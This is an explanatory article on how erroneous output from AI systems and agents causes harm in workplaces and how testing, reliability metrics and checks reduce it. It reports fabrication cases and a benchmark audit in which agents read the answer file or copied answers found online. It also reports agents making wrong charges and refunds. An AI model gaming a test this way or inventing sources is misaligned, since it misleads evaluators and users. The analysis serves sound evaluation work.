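# Preventing harm from erroneous AI output at work: tests, checks, monitoring and acceptable error

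## Erroneous output and how it causes harm at work

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to draft reports, read invoices, answer customers and score job applicants. Some systems, usually called agents, also change records or send payments in company software. All these systems sometimes produce erroneous output, meaning an answer, document, score or action that is wrong for its intended task. An error that nobody caused on purpose is an unintended failure, as opposed to an attack or deliberate misuse.

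Much erroneous output does no harm, for example when a clerk notices an odd figure or a customer ignores a strange reply. Harm begins when somebody relies on the output, or software acts on it, before anyone has found the mistake. The deployer (the organisation that uses an AI system in its work, rather than the one that built it) can therefore reduce harm by obtaining a system that errs less often and by arranging its work so that errors are found in time.

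A hypothetical company receives 10,000 supplier invoices a month. An AI assistant reads each one and drafts a payment, filling in the supplier, bank account, amount and date. In 2% of the drafts, at least one of these entries is wrong. That is 200 wrong drafts a month, or about ten of the roughly 500 produced each working day, and nothing on the screen distinguishes them from the correct ones. If the company paid every draft as written, all 200 would be escaped errors, meaning errors that have passed every check and reached someone who relies on them. The residual error rate, which is the share of outputs still wrong after all checks, would be 2%. A check that caught and corrected 150 of the 200 wrong drafts would leave 50 and lower the rate to 0.5%. The rate doesn't measure how much money those 50 would lose the company. Paying two days early would lose it a little interest, but it might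 never recover €80,000 sent to a stranger's account.

### Fault, error, failure and harm

Engineers had terms for such events long before language models. The terms come from dependability engineering, the study of how to build computing systems that people can justifiably trust. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the central ones. A system delivers a service to users, who may be people or other systems. A failure is an event in which that service deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error.

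A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it and produces an error. That error causes further errors as the computation continues, and the service fails when an error reaches the output users receive. Suppose the invoice assistant mishandles decimal commas. This fault stays dormant as long as suppliers write amounts with a decimal point. When an invoice arrives for 1.250,00 euros, the assistant stores the amount as 1.25 (the error), and the draft shows a payment of €1.25 (the failure).

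Avižienis and colleagues point out that when one component fails, its failure becomes an external fault for the component that depends on it. The wrong draft is therefore a bad input to the accounts department. If a clerk corrects it, the department still delivers correct service to its suppliers even though one of its parts has failed.

Most people call the wrong output itself an error, which differs from this scheme. The two usages are compatible because they refer to different systems. An erroneous output is a failure of the AI system, but for the organisation around it, the output is only an error, a bad state that may or may not lead to a failure of the whole system.

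Avižienis and colleagues treat harm as part of a failure's severity, not as a separate link in the chain. They grade severity by comparing the cost of a failure with the benefit of correct service. In a minor failure the two are similar, and in a catastrophic one the cost is orders of magnitude higher. A single system can fail in both ways. If a correct draft saves the invented company €3 of a clerk's time, a wrong date is a minor failure, but sending €80,000 to the wrong account is catastrophic, because it costs more than 20,000 times what a correct draft is worth. Avižienis and colleagues still count a system that occasionally fails as dependable if its failures are no more frequent and no more severe than is acceptable, but somebody has to decide what is acceptable, because the engineering does not settle it.

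The same paper separates signalled failures, which come with a warning, from unsignalled ones. When a scanner jams and flashes a red light, the failure is signalled and does little harm beyond the delay. The 200 wrong drafts are unsignalled failures. Most failures of language models are also unsignalled, because their false sentences are as fluent as their true ones.

### Accuracy, reliability, robustness and safety

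Vendors and buyers often use these four words interchangeably, but a system can have one of the properties without the others.

Accuracy is the share of correct outputs on a set of cases. The invoice assistant is 98% accurate. This figure is an average, and it does not show when the errors occur or how bad they are.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses an international standard's definition of reliability, which is the ability to perform as required "without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". Suppose two assistants each draft 120,000 invoices a year and get 2,400 wrong. One makes about 200 errors every month, while the other makes none until December and then gets 24% of that month's invoices wrong. Their accuracy over the year is the same, but a company could plan its checks around the steady one and would have no warning of the other's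 errors in December.

ISO/IEC (2021), published jointly by the two main international standards bodies, defines robustness as the "ability of an AI system to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". An assistant is robust in this sense if it still gets 98% of drafts right after a large supplier redesigns its invoices. The definition sets no minimum level of performance, so a system that errs on two invoices in five in all conditions would still count as perfectly robust, though it would be useless. According to a note to the definition, changes in the input data are the main concern, but hardware failure and other circumstances also count.

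"Any circumstances" is also more than anyone can test or promise. A later standard in the same series, ISO/IEC (2023), instead ties robustness to a domain, a set of possible inputs with stated attributes. One of its examples is a face-recognition task restricted to faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels. The counterpart at work is a system's operating conditions, meaning the users, inputs, tools and tasks for which the deployer has tested and approved it. For the invoice assistant, these might be typed invoices in English or German from suppliers already on file. A handwritten invoice from a new supplier falls outside these conditions, so the 98% figure does not apply to it.

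NIST adopts a definition under which an AI system is safe if, within stated conditions of use, it does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment. Because safety concerns consequences, an assistant that can only draft payments of up to €500 to known suppliers is fairly safe even if its accuracy is poor. It is safer than a much more accurate assistant that can pay any sum into any account. NIST adds that some types of failure cause greater harm than others, and that people may have to step in where a system cannot detect or correct its own errors.

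### Technical and social robustness

Each of these definitions describes a system. The idea that robustness also depends on a system's surroundings became prominent in European policy through a change of wording between December 2018 and April 2019.

The European Commission appointed 52 experts, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, to write ethical guidance on AI. The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) said that trustworthy AI should have an "ethical purpose" and be "technically robust and reliable". The group included the second requirement because, even with good intentions, "a lack of technological mastery can cause unintentional harm". The draft received more than 500 comments. The final guidelines of April 2019 said that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, the last of these "both from a technical and social perspective". The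 Commission's web page for the guidelines, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), paraphrases this as technical robustness "while taking into account its social environment".

The draft attributed unintended harm to engineers who had not mastered their technology, which suggests better engineering as the remedy. The final wording allows for harm even when a system works as well as can be expected, for example because staff don't know its limits, nobody is responsible for checking it, or a customer who receives a wrong answer has nowhere to complain.

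The group had already raised this concern in its December draft, which listed human oversight and accountability among its ten requirements. The draft specified that people at work should be free to depart from what a system recommends. Under robustness, it required systems "to adequately cope with erroneous outcomes", for example by asking for a human operator before going on. It also discussed how redress may differ from case to case. Money may make up for a system's wrongful refusal to reimburse a medicine claim, but a victim of discrimination may need an explanation and an apology at least as much as money. The April text then made the social surroundings part of the meaning of robustness itself.

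On this reading, technical robustness means a system keeps performing acceptably when inputs, wording, tools or conditions vary. Social robustness means the people, rules and institutions around the system keep its errors from causing harm. Social robustness matters even when technical robustness is strong because, as Avižienis and colleagues remark, faults are unavoidable and no system is totally reliable or safe.

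### Kinds of error

Errors can be sorted by cause or by appearance. In *Omission and commission errors underlying AI failures*, Chanda and Banerjee (2022) reconstructed known failures and identified 28 causal factors. Each factor is something that developers or operators either failed to do or should not have done, and each belongs to the system's inputs, processing or outputs. This classification helps engineers who have to repair a system, but grouping errors by appearance is more practical for someone who has just received an output, because that person sees only the output and each kind of error needs a different check.

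**Wrong content** is output that has the right form but a false value. Chanda and Banerjee recount a case in eastern China in which traffic camera software classified a driver as holding a phone when he was scratching his face. The authority cancelled the fine after he complained. Anyone can find such a mistake by comparing the output with its source, in this case the photograph.

**Fabrication** is output that refers to something that does not exist, such as a book, a quotation or a company policy. The checker has no source to compare it with, so they have to search for the item and, if they find nothing, be confident that they would have found it if it existed.

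An **omission** leaves out something important, even though everything the output says is true. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (May 2026) cites a Yale School of Medicine study of clinical notes, in which AI drafts often lacked important details such as how long a patient's symptoms had lasted. A reader who has only the note cannot see what is missing, unlike someone who was in the room or has a recording.

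**Inconsistency between runs** means that the same input can produce different outputs. Language models commonly choose each next word partly at random, so two employees who ask the same assistant the same question may get different answers. Ordinary software can have a similar problem, and dependability engineers call a fault "elusive" if nobody can reproduce it at will. If a system misreads a certain invoice one time in ten, a single test on that invoice has a 90% chance of missing the error.

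**A correct output used for the wrong purpose** is the hardest kind to locate, because inspecting the output reveals no error. The invoice assistant may read an amount correctly, but if a manager then takes the draft payment as proof that the goods arrived, the company pays for goods it never received. Avižienis and colleagues recognize that a service can meet its specification and still fail if the specification did not describe what the system was for.

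### Why language models fabricate

Of these kinds of error, fabrication surprises newcomers most, because people often get numbers wrong or forget details but rarely invent a book. *Documents released under FOI* (2025), a set of letters that Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations released under freedom of information (FOI), includes an example. A consultants' report for the department cited page numbers from a 2021 book by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State*. Crawford confirmed that she never wrote it. She did write *The Rule of Law and the Australian Constitution* (2017) and blog posts with titles similar to those in the report.

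A language model produces text piece by piece, using patterns from an enormous body of writing to compute how probable each possible next piece is, given the text so far. References follow a strict pattern of author, title, publisher, year and page, which is easy to learn because the training text contains countless examples. Whether a particular scholar wrote a particular book is harder to learn, because that fact may appear only a few times or not at all. When the fact is missing, the most probable continuation is still a well-formed reference, with a real author and a title much like that author's real titles, and nothing in the procedure itself looks the book up.

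Whether a model says "I don't know" instead depends partly on how its developers train and grade it. Suppose a test awards one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average, so even an unlikely guess does better on average than a blank. If a wrong answer loses *c* points, a guess scores *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a three-point penalty, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. A developer who selects models using tests that don't penalize wrong answers will tend to end up with models that guess.

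Dan Klein, a Berkeley computer scientist who also runs the technical side of an AI company, described the problem more broadly to Axios. He said developers optimise for speed, user satisfaction, helpfulness and task completion, none of which is the same as truth, and he called the systems "plausibility engines". Klein's company has an interest in this claim, but the claim is consistent with the arithmetic above.

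The wording of a request can make fabrication more likely. If an employee asks for five published examples of a practice, a model trained to be helpful will tend to supply five, even if fewer exist. Developers try to reduce fabrication through retrieval, in which software fetches relevant documents and the model writes its answer from them. According to Axios, this has made answers more accurate, but not fully accurate. It also changes the kind of error that occurs, since a model can misreport a document it has been given.

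How often a model fabricates depends on the model, the question, whether the model has documents to work from, and what the tester counts as fabrication. A company can infer little from a low rate on summaries of supplied documents about references a model writes from memory, and even less about invoices. A falling rate also doesn't guarantee less harm. Obvious nonsense is easy to catch, as Axios notes, and people whose assistant is nearly always right may stop checking it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

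### From error to harm

Public cases are good evidence of how an error turns into a loss, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens because they are a skewed sample. When a firm catches an error before release, there is no public record of it, so the known cases are those in which every check failed or nobody ran one.

**Deloitte Australia.** Deloitte, one of the largest consulting firms, wrote the report that cited the non-existent Crawford book. The department commissioned it in December 2024 to find out whether the computer system behind the Targeted Compliance Framework was working as intended. Under the framework, Australia penalises jobseekers on benefits who miss their obligations. The final report, dated July 2025, ran to 237 pages and cost about US$290,000. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, alerted the media to its errors (Fortune,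 2025), and in August a journalist put a list of them to the department.

The report contained several kinds of error. It cited two books by Crawford that do not exist, one of them on five pages, and an article by another scholar that nobody could find. It contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. It also cited a real article by Terry Carney, under the wrong title, to support a principle of modular software design. According to the journalist's enquiry, Carney's article argues against excessive conditions on welfare.

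Deloitte staff had used generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, and the firm accepted that the tools had probably contributed to the errors. Anyone who looked up each reference in a library catalogue would have found the false ones in an afternoon. Deloitte (2025) later conceded, in a letter of apology from its chief executive, that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". A second safeguard, telling the client how AI was used, also failed. The department had agreed to the use of AI only for analysing computer code. Under Deloitte's own policy on disclosing AI use to clients, staff should have told the department about the other uses. The firm admitted that they did not follow the policy, so the department had no particular reason to distrust the footnotes.

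Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, demanded that Deloitte return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, and Fortune reported that the firm would pay a partial refund. The department also lost staff time and suffered damage to its reputation, and several scholars found their names attached to work they had not done.

Deloitte maintains that the corrections do not affect its findings and recommendations. That may be true of conclusions based on the analysis of code, but it is harder to accept for any passage that relied on the Carney article. Deloitte called the review behind this assurance independent, but the firm's own Chief Risk Officer oversaw it. Rishniw had warned that the errors risked undermining "the substance and credibility" of the analysis, and a reader who finds invented sources in one chapter has good reason to question the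 others. A later article in Fortune (2025) was about fabricated research in another Deloitte report, written for a government in Canada.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the loss fell first on a customer. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts that Jake Moffatt consulted the airline's chatbot after his grandmother died. According to the chatbot's reply, he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards, within 90 days. The airline had no such policy and refused his claim.

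Air Canada did not check the chatbot's answer against its actual fare rules before the answer reached a customer, and no employee reviewed it. Moffatt could hardly be expected to check it himself, because it came through the company's own support channel and looked like any other statement of its policy. When he applied for the discount, Air Canada could still have limited the harm by honouring the promise and then correcting the chatbot. Instead, it argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

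In February 2024 the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected that argument, which tribunal member Christopher Rivers called "a remarkable submission", and ordered the airline to pay. The ruling didn't change the technical failure, but it moved the loss from the customer to the company. That happened only because Moffatt was willing to take a case to an outside institution over the price of a plane ticket, and other customers in his position might well have given up.

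KPMG had to withdraw a report on the business use of AI agents less than a year after the Deloitte affair. It had released the report in October 2025. *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations* (Sherman, 2026) relayed an analysis by GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text. Only five of KPMG's 45 citations pointed accurately to real sources. Another 28 referred to real sources but had altered titles or invented details, and 12 were too vague or flawed for GPTZero to tell whether a source existed. About half of the claims that rested on these citations appeared to be false or misattributed. GPTZero guessed that an AI research tool had overcomplied with a request for examples of AI agents in use.

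GPTZero profits from attention to such cases, and KPMG, in the statement that Sherman quotes, neither confirmed nor denied that AI had caused the errors. At least one mistake is clear whether or not AI caused it. The news site *The Register* noticed that the report said 55% of chief executives rank AI as a top investment priority, while KPMG's own survey had found 71%. Staff could have caught this by checking the figure against the survey, and KPMG's guidelines already required them to validate content and verify sources. The report stayed in circulation for about eight months, until June 2026, and any reader who relied on it in that time unknowingly bore the consequences of its errors.

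## Testing a system before it is used

A company considering the invoice assistant would normally try it on past invoices first and count the correct drafts. The average is useful for rejecting poor systems, but it doesn't show that a system is fit for the job, because it hides the pattern and timing of the errors.

Suppose two systems each get 90% of drafts right. System A always fails on the same tenth of invoices, say those with handwritten corrections, and always gets the rest right. System B has a 10% chance of failing on any invoice. In a single pass over 1,000 past invoices, both would produce about 100 wrong drafts, so the company could not tell them apart by their scores.

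With A, the company can find out which invoices cause trouble, send those to a clerk and rely on the other drafts. With B, any draft may be wrong, so a clerk has to check them all. But running B several times on the same invoice and comparing the drafts would reveal many of its errors, whereas A's drafts may agree with one another and still be wrong.

The gap widens if success means getting the same task right five times in a row. A still succeeds on 90% of tasks, but B succeeds on only 0.9⁵, or 59%. Toloka, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, made this comparison for real models in *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*. Most models' five-out-of-five scores were 11 to 23 percentage points below their single-attempt scores. A would lose no points and B would lose 31, so these models probably failed in both ways.

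### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University turned this difference into a set of measurements in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They looked at how aviation, nuclear power, car making and other safety-critical industries judge their systems, and found four recurring concerns, which they call consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They then defined twelve metrics for these concerns, each running from 0 to 1. They released the study in February 2026 and later extended it to newer models.

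**Consistency** means that a system behaves the same way when it repeats a task under identical conditions. For each task, let *p* be the share of runs that succeed. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 0.25, when *p* is one half. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which simplifies to (2*p* − 1)². Therefore:

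outcome consistency = the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks

For system A, *p* is 1 on nine tasks out of ten and 0 on the tenth. Both values make (2*p* − 1)² equal to 1, so A scores 1. For system B, *p* is 0.9 on every task, so B scores (1.8 − 1)², or 0.64. A system that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0.

These scores assume that the tester knows *p* exactly. Rabanser and colleagues estimated it from five runs per task, which makes an erratic system look more consistent than it is. B would get all five runs right on 59% of tasks by chance, and each of those tasks would score 1, so its measured consistency would average about 0.71 instead of 0.64.

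Older figures from the study need more caution because the first version of the formula contained a mistake. It gave a score of 0 to every task whose runs did not all have the same outcome, even if four out of five succeeded. Normal Tech's *New Paper*, the newsletter post that announced the study, reported outcome consistency between 30% and 75% before the formula was corrected.

The other consistency metrics compare an agent's runs by the kinds of action it takes, their order, and the time and money it uses. Order matters most to someone who has to audit the agent's work.

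**Robustness** is accuracy under changed conditions divided by accuracy under normal conditions, capped at 1. If the invoice assistant gets 490 of 500 drafts right normally and 441 right when the same requests are reworded, its robustness to rewording is 441/490, or 0.90. Rabanser and colleagues calculate separate ratios for rewording, faults in the tools an agent uses, and changes in data formats.

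**Predictability** concerns whether a system's stated confidence gives users any warning of failure. It matters mainly for deciding which outputs a person should check.

The study defines **safety** narrowly, as how often an agent breaks stated rules, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity, and how severe the violations are. The researchers give each violating task a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to its worst violation. To get the safety score, they multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average weight of those tasks, and subtract the product from 1.

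Rabanser and colleagues average the first three dimensions into an overall reliability score but leave safety out, because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves perfectly on 99% of tasks and causes a catastrophe on the rest has a safety score of 0.99. If it scored 0.80 on each of the other dimensions, including safety would raise its overall score from 0.80 to 0.85. They therefore treat safety separately, as a hard constraint that any deterioration would violate.

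### What the Princeton experiment found

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, working with files and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, where the agent talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings or issue refunds.

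The researchers ran each model on each task five times. They turned off random word choice where a model allowed it, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences that depend on server load. They then repeated the tasks with five rewordings of each instruction, with faults in the tools, and with altered names and formats in the data.

The table shows Princeton's results for some of these models. The figures for Google's Gemini models come from *Provider*, those for OpenAI's models from *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and those for an early Anthropic model from *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

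| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Robustness to rewording | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | GAIA | 52.5% | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 76.2% | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | τ-bench | 71.8% | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | τ-bench | 82.1% | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.2 (no reasoning) | τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
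| GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

GPT-5.5's accuracy on the airline tasks was 19 percentage points higher than GPT-5.2's, but its outcome consistency was only 0.03 higher. Its consistency also depended heavily on the type of work. Princeton's *Agent* entry for GPT-5.5 gives an aggregate consistency of 0.84 on τ-bench but 0.61 on GAIA, where tasks are more open-ended. A buyer who had seen only the airline results would have expected much more consistent performance on open-ended tasks.

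Rewording the instructions reduced accuracy more than technical faults did. On the GAIA benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 97% of its accuracy when tools failed, but only 69% when the instructions contained typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Its normal accuracy was 46.7%, so it got about 32% of the reworded tasks right. A newer model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, kept 88% of its accuracy on the reworded tasks.

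The safety results matter to any company that wants an agent to handle money, because wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models. GPT-5.5 had a combined safety score of 0.96, even though it broke at least one rule in about 6% of airline tasks, with an average weight of 0.6. This is a good reason to look at the violation rate and the average weight separately.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in capability brought only small gains in reliability. Their results support this more strongly on the GAIA benchmark than on the airline tasks. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash, the share of failed airline tasks fell from 41% to 19%, while overall reliability rose from 0.72 to 0.86, so the failure rate and the gap to perfect reliability both roughly halved. On GAIA, failures fell by about 60%, but the gap to perfect reliability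 fell by less than 40%. According to the team's results website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) later applied the same framework to agents on CORE-Bench, which tests whether they can reproduce the results of scientific papers, and found broadly similar results. The best agents had already become too accurate for the benchmark to separate them, but agents with identical average accuracy could still differ substantially in consistency. None of the agents' confidence ratings distinguished successes from failures better than random guessing.

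### Objections to the metrics

Reliability metrics add information beyond accuracy when a system is less than perfectly accurate, as the example of systems A and B shows. Perhaps the most obvious objection is that reliability is just capability under another name, since a system that is always right is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy, but point out that current models are far from it.

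Reliability scores can also be high for systems that fail consistently. Claude 3 Haiku failed about four in five airline tasks, but it did so regularly enough to score 0.76 for outcome consistency. Rewording did not lower its accuracy, perhaps because its accuracy was already so low. In Princeton's *Benchmark* table for GAIA, an agent with 25.7% accuracy has the same overall reliability score, 0.82, as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has 76.2% accuracy. A buyer should therefore reject systems that are too inaccurate before comparing the rest on reliability.

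The predictability score has the opposite problem, because it partly repeats accuracy. It is 1 minus the average squared gap between an agent's confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent that always claims to be 100% sure has a gap of 0 when it is right and 1 when it is wrong, so its predictability equals its accuracy. Gemini 3.5 Flash, with an accuracy of 80.8% on τ-bench, scored 0.82 for predictability, only slightly above the 0.808 it would have scored by always claiming to be 100% sure.

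The near-perfect results for tool faults are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers triggered a fault in 20% of tool calls, but according to their pseudocode, the test software retried each faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. All three retries would fail about 10% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so only about 2% of all calls would have ended in a lasting fault. An agent can do well with so few lasting faults even if it is not good at handling them.

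Consistency is also not always desirable. A brainstorming tool should vary its suggestions, as Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) notes that choosing partly at random can beat any fixed choice when a decision-maker wants the best possible worst-case result. Neither exception applies to a system that pays invoices, because the same invoice should always lead to the same payment.

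Other limits listed in the study include its use of only two benchmarks, one software setup for each, and a language model (GPT-4o) to judge safety. The results also provide no direct evidence about models released since mid-2026. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) argues that systems that act on their surroundings or retain memory also need tests of recoverability and governability, roughly whether the system can return to a sound state after a failure and whether people can keep it under control.

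### What a test without errors proves

Even if the invoice assistant gets every test case right, its error rate could still be well above zero, and the smaller the test, the higher that rate could be.

Let *e* be the true error rate. The chance of getting one case right is 1 − *e*, and the chance of getting *n* independent cases right is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, statisticians commonly look for the *e* at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance of happening:

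(1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *e*) = ln 0.05, which is nearly −3. For small *e*, ln(1 − *e*) is close to −*e*, so *e* is about 3/*n*. The error rate is therefore below 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

If a system makes no errors on 300 test cases, the upper bound on its error rate is about 1% at 95% confidence. An assistant that gets 1% of invoices wrong would still make no errors in such a test about one time in twenty. A company that receives 10,000 invoices a month and has tested the assistant on 300 of them, with no errors, can't rule out close to 100 wrong drafts a month. If the assistant makes one error in the test, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

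Showing that an error rate is ten times lower requires ten times as many test cases without an error, which is a serious problem for rare, severe errors. Suppose the assistant sends money to a stranger's account once in 10,000 invoices. That would happen about once a month at this company, and each payment might cost €80,000. A test with 300 cases has a 3% chance of including such an error. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the company would need 30,000 cases without an error, or three months of invoices with verified answers.

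Rabanser and colleagues cite an aviation target of at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this through trials alone would take about three billion flight hours without a catastrophe, or more than 340,000 years of flying for a single aircraft. Engineers therefore also have to rely on other evidence, such as analysis of how parts can fail.

A company can sometimes test fewer cases by choosing only those in which a given error can occur. Suppose the assistant can pay the wrong account only when an invoice shows new bank details, and 1% of invoices do. The company can then test 300 of those invoices. If the assistant makes no such errors, the test bounds the error rate among invoices with new bank details at 1%, and therefore the rate among all invoices at 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000. Establishing the same bound with random invoices would take 30,000 of them.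 The saving depends on the assumption about when the error can occur, which the company has to check separately.

The bound also assumes that the cases are independent and drawn from the same mix as the real work. Running 60 invoices five times each gives 300 results, but if the assistant behaves like system A, the repeated runs add no information, and the bound is about 5% instead of 1%. Using 300 invoices from one supplier has much the same weakness. If developers correct the assistant's mistakes and then rerun the same cases, a clean result mostly shows that they fixed those cases, so the company needs new cases for the retest.

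### Building a test for one workplace

Public benchmark rankings are a poor substitute for testing a system on the company's own work. When Toloka broke its results down by field, the models ranked differently in each one. Claude Opus 4.6 came first in manufacturing but was average in the other fields.

A company also has an advantage over benchmark writers. In classical engineering, a reliability figure requires a definition of failure, a known distribution of demands and fixed operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues explain that general-purpose agents lack all three, since nobody can list in advance everything users may ask of them. For a single job, a company can supply all three by writing down which errors count as severe, the usual mix of invoices and the assistant's operating conditions.

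It should also decide beforehand which results would be good enough. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a proposal for testing agents, requires testers to set minimum results before any runs and to report each metric separately instead of merging them into one score. Managers who choose a minimum after seeing the results can too easily adjust it to suit a system they already want. The right minimum depends on how the output will be used. An agent that is right 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful to someone who reviews its drafts, as Rabanser and colleagues note, but unacceptable if it acts alone.

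**Ordinary and difficult cases.** A random sample of recent invoices gives an estimate of the error rate in ordinary work. A second set should contain cases that staff find difficult, such as credit notes, duplicates, blurred scans and amounts with decimal commas. It should also include some invoices outside the operating conditions, which the system should refuse. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) advises against averaging results from such stress tests with ordinary results. The combined figure would depend mostly on how many difficult cases the testers included.

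Testers need to check a test's answer key as well as its inputs. In τ-bench, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks had defects. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* description of the corrected version, some answer keys had wrong passenger details and some required cancellations that the airline's policy forbids. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.8% on the full set and 71.8% on the 26 sound tasks. The removed tasks may also have been harder, which would explain part of the difference, but a 19-point gap could change a purchasing decision.

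The assistant should not be able to look up the answers during a test. In an audit, Princeton's researchers found that agents could reach a file containing GAIA's correct answers, and that some had gone directly to copies of the benchmark online. Similarly, a workplace assistant that can search the accounting system could find last year's payment for the invoice in the test. The audit also found that agents had failed every task involving an Excel spreadsheet because a software component was missing, which made them look worse than they were.

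To test how a system handles rewording, the Princeton team had GPT-4o rewrite instructions the way hurried people type. A question about the population of a capital city became a fragment ending in "latest census pls". A company can use real messages from its staff, or generate variants and have a person confirm that the meaning is unchanged. A small rewording can change an instruction, as when "Pay by the 5th" becomes "Pay on the 5th", which rules out paying early.

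**Tool faults.** Testers can make the supplier database respond slowly, fail or return wrong data, and watch what the assistant does. In the Princeton study, 90% of the injected faults were timeouts, server errors, connection failures or refusals because of too many requests, which are all easy to notice. The other 10% were incomplete, garbled or empty replies. A company should probably include more of those, because an assistant can mistake an empty reply for proof that a supplier does not exist.

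**Repeated runs.** *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends extra runs where results vary or mistakes would be costly. The company might run every invoice three times, then add runs for invoices where the drafts disagree or the amount is large. These runs measure how much the assistant's drafts vary for the same invoice. They are not a substitute for testing more invoices when the company estimates its error rate.

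**Results by subgroup.** Suppose 500 of the 10,000 monthly invoices come from German suppliers, and the assistant gets 150 of those wrong and 50 of the other 9,500. The overall error rate is still 2%, but for German suppliers it is 30%. A random sample of 300 invoices would contain only about 15 German ones, and even if the assistant read all 15 correctly, the error rate for that group could be as high as 18%. The company has to collect more cases for any small group that matters to it.

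Testers should also check how the assistant reached its result. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends that companies require evidence about the process as well as the outcome before release, since an agent can get a right answer by luck. If the invoice assistant copies an account number from the invoice without consulting the supplier register, the payment will usually be correct. The test should still record a failure, because the assistant would also copy a wrong number.

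### Silent trials

Tests on past invoices can't reproduce everything that happens in live work, such as a new supplier, a missing attachment or a newly replaced scanner. A silent trial therefore runs the system on live cases while staff work as before. The company records the outputs, but nobody acts on them.

Suppose the invoice company does this for a month with 10,000 invoices (the figures here are invented). The assistant's drafts differ from the clerks' entries on 310 invoices. A senior accountant checks each difference and finds that the assistant was wrong on 240, the clerk on 50 and both on 20. The assistant's known error rate is 2.6%, somewhat higher than the 2% in the earlier test. The clerks' known rate is 0.7%, which gives the company a realistic standard for judging the assistant. If 90 of the assistant's errors were on invoices that one supplier had redesigned during the month,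 the company would also have found a weakness that no sample of old invoices could have revealed.

A draft can match the clerk's entry and still be wrong, since both the assistant and the clerk may have misread the same smudged digit. So the accountant should also check a random sample of the 9,690 matching cases. If a sample of 300 contains no errors, the bound of 3/*n* still allows nearly 100 errors among the rest. Clerks should not see the drafts during the trial, because seeing the assistant's figure makes them more likely to enter it.

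The method suits systems that produce one output per case. With a chatbot, only the first reply is fully comparable, because the customer's next message responds to what the human employee wrote. Similarly, if the company blocks the first action of an agent that changes records, the agent never encounters the situation that action would have created. Testers therefore need a copy of the company's software in which the agent can act without consequences.

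A silent trial also can't show whether the clerks will develop automation bias once they see the drafts. The company can find that out only by letting a small group work with the drafts and checking their results. It will need to test again after any change to the model or its instructions.

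## Automatic checks on each output

The invoice company can estimate from testing how many drafts will be wrong, but not which ones. To find those, it has to check each draft before anyone pays it. Software can do some of this checking, with methods ranging from fixed rules, whose warnings are almost certainly correct, to a second language model, whose warnings are judgments that may be wrong.

### Kinds of check

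The most certain checks are rules about format and range. No payment can fall due on 31 February, and an ordinary invoice can't have a negative total. International bank account numbers contain two check digits calculated from the rest of the number, so a number with one misread digit is invalid. But a wrong value can still meet these rules. If the assistant correctly copies another supplier's account number, the number passes the check and the money goes to the wrong company.

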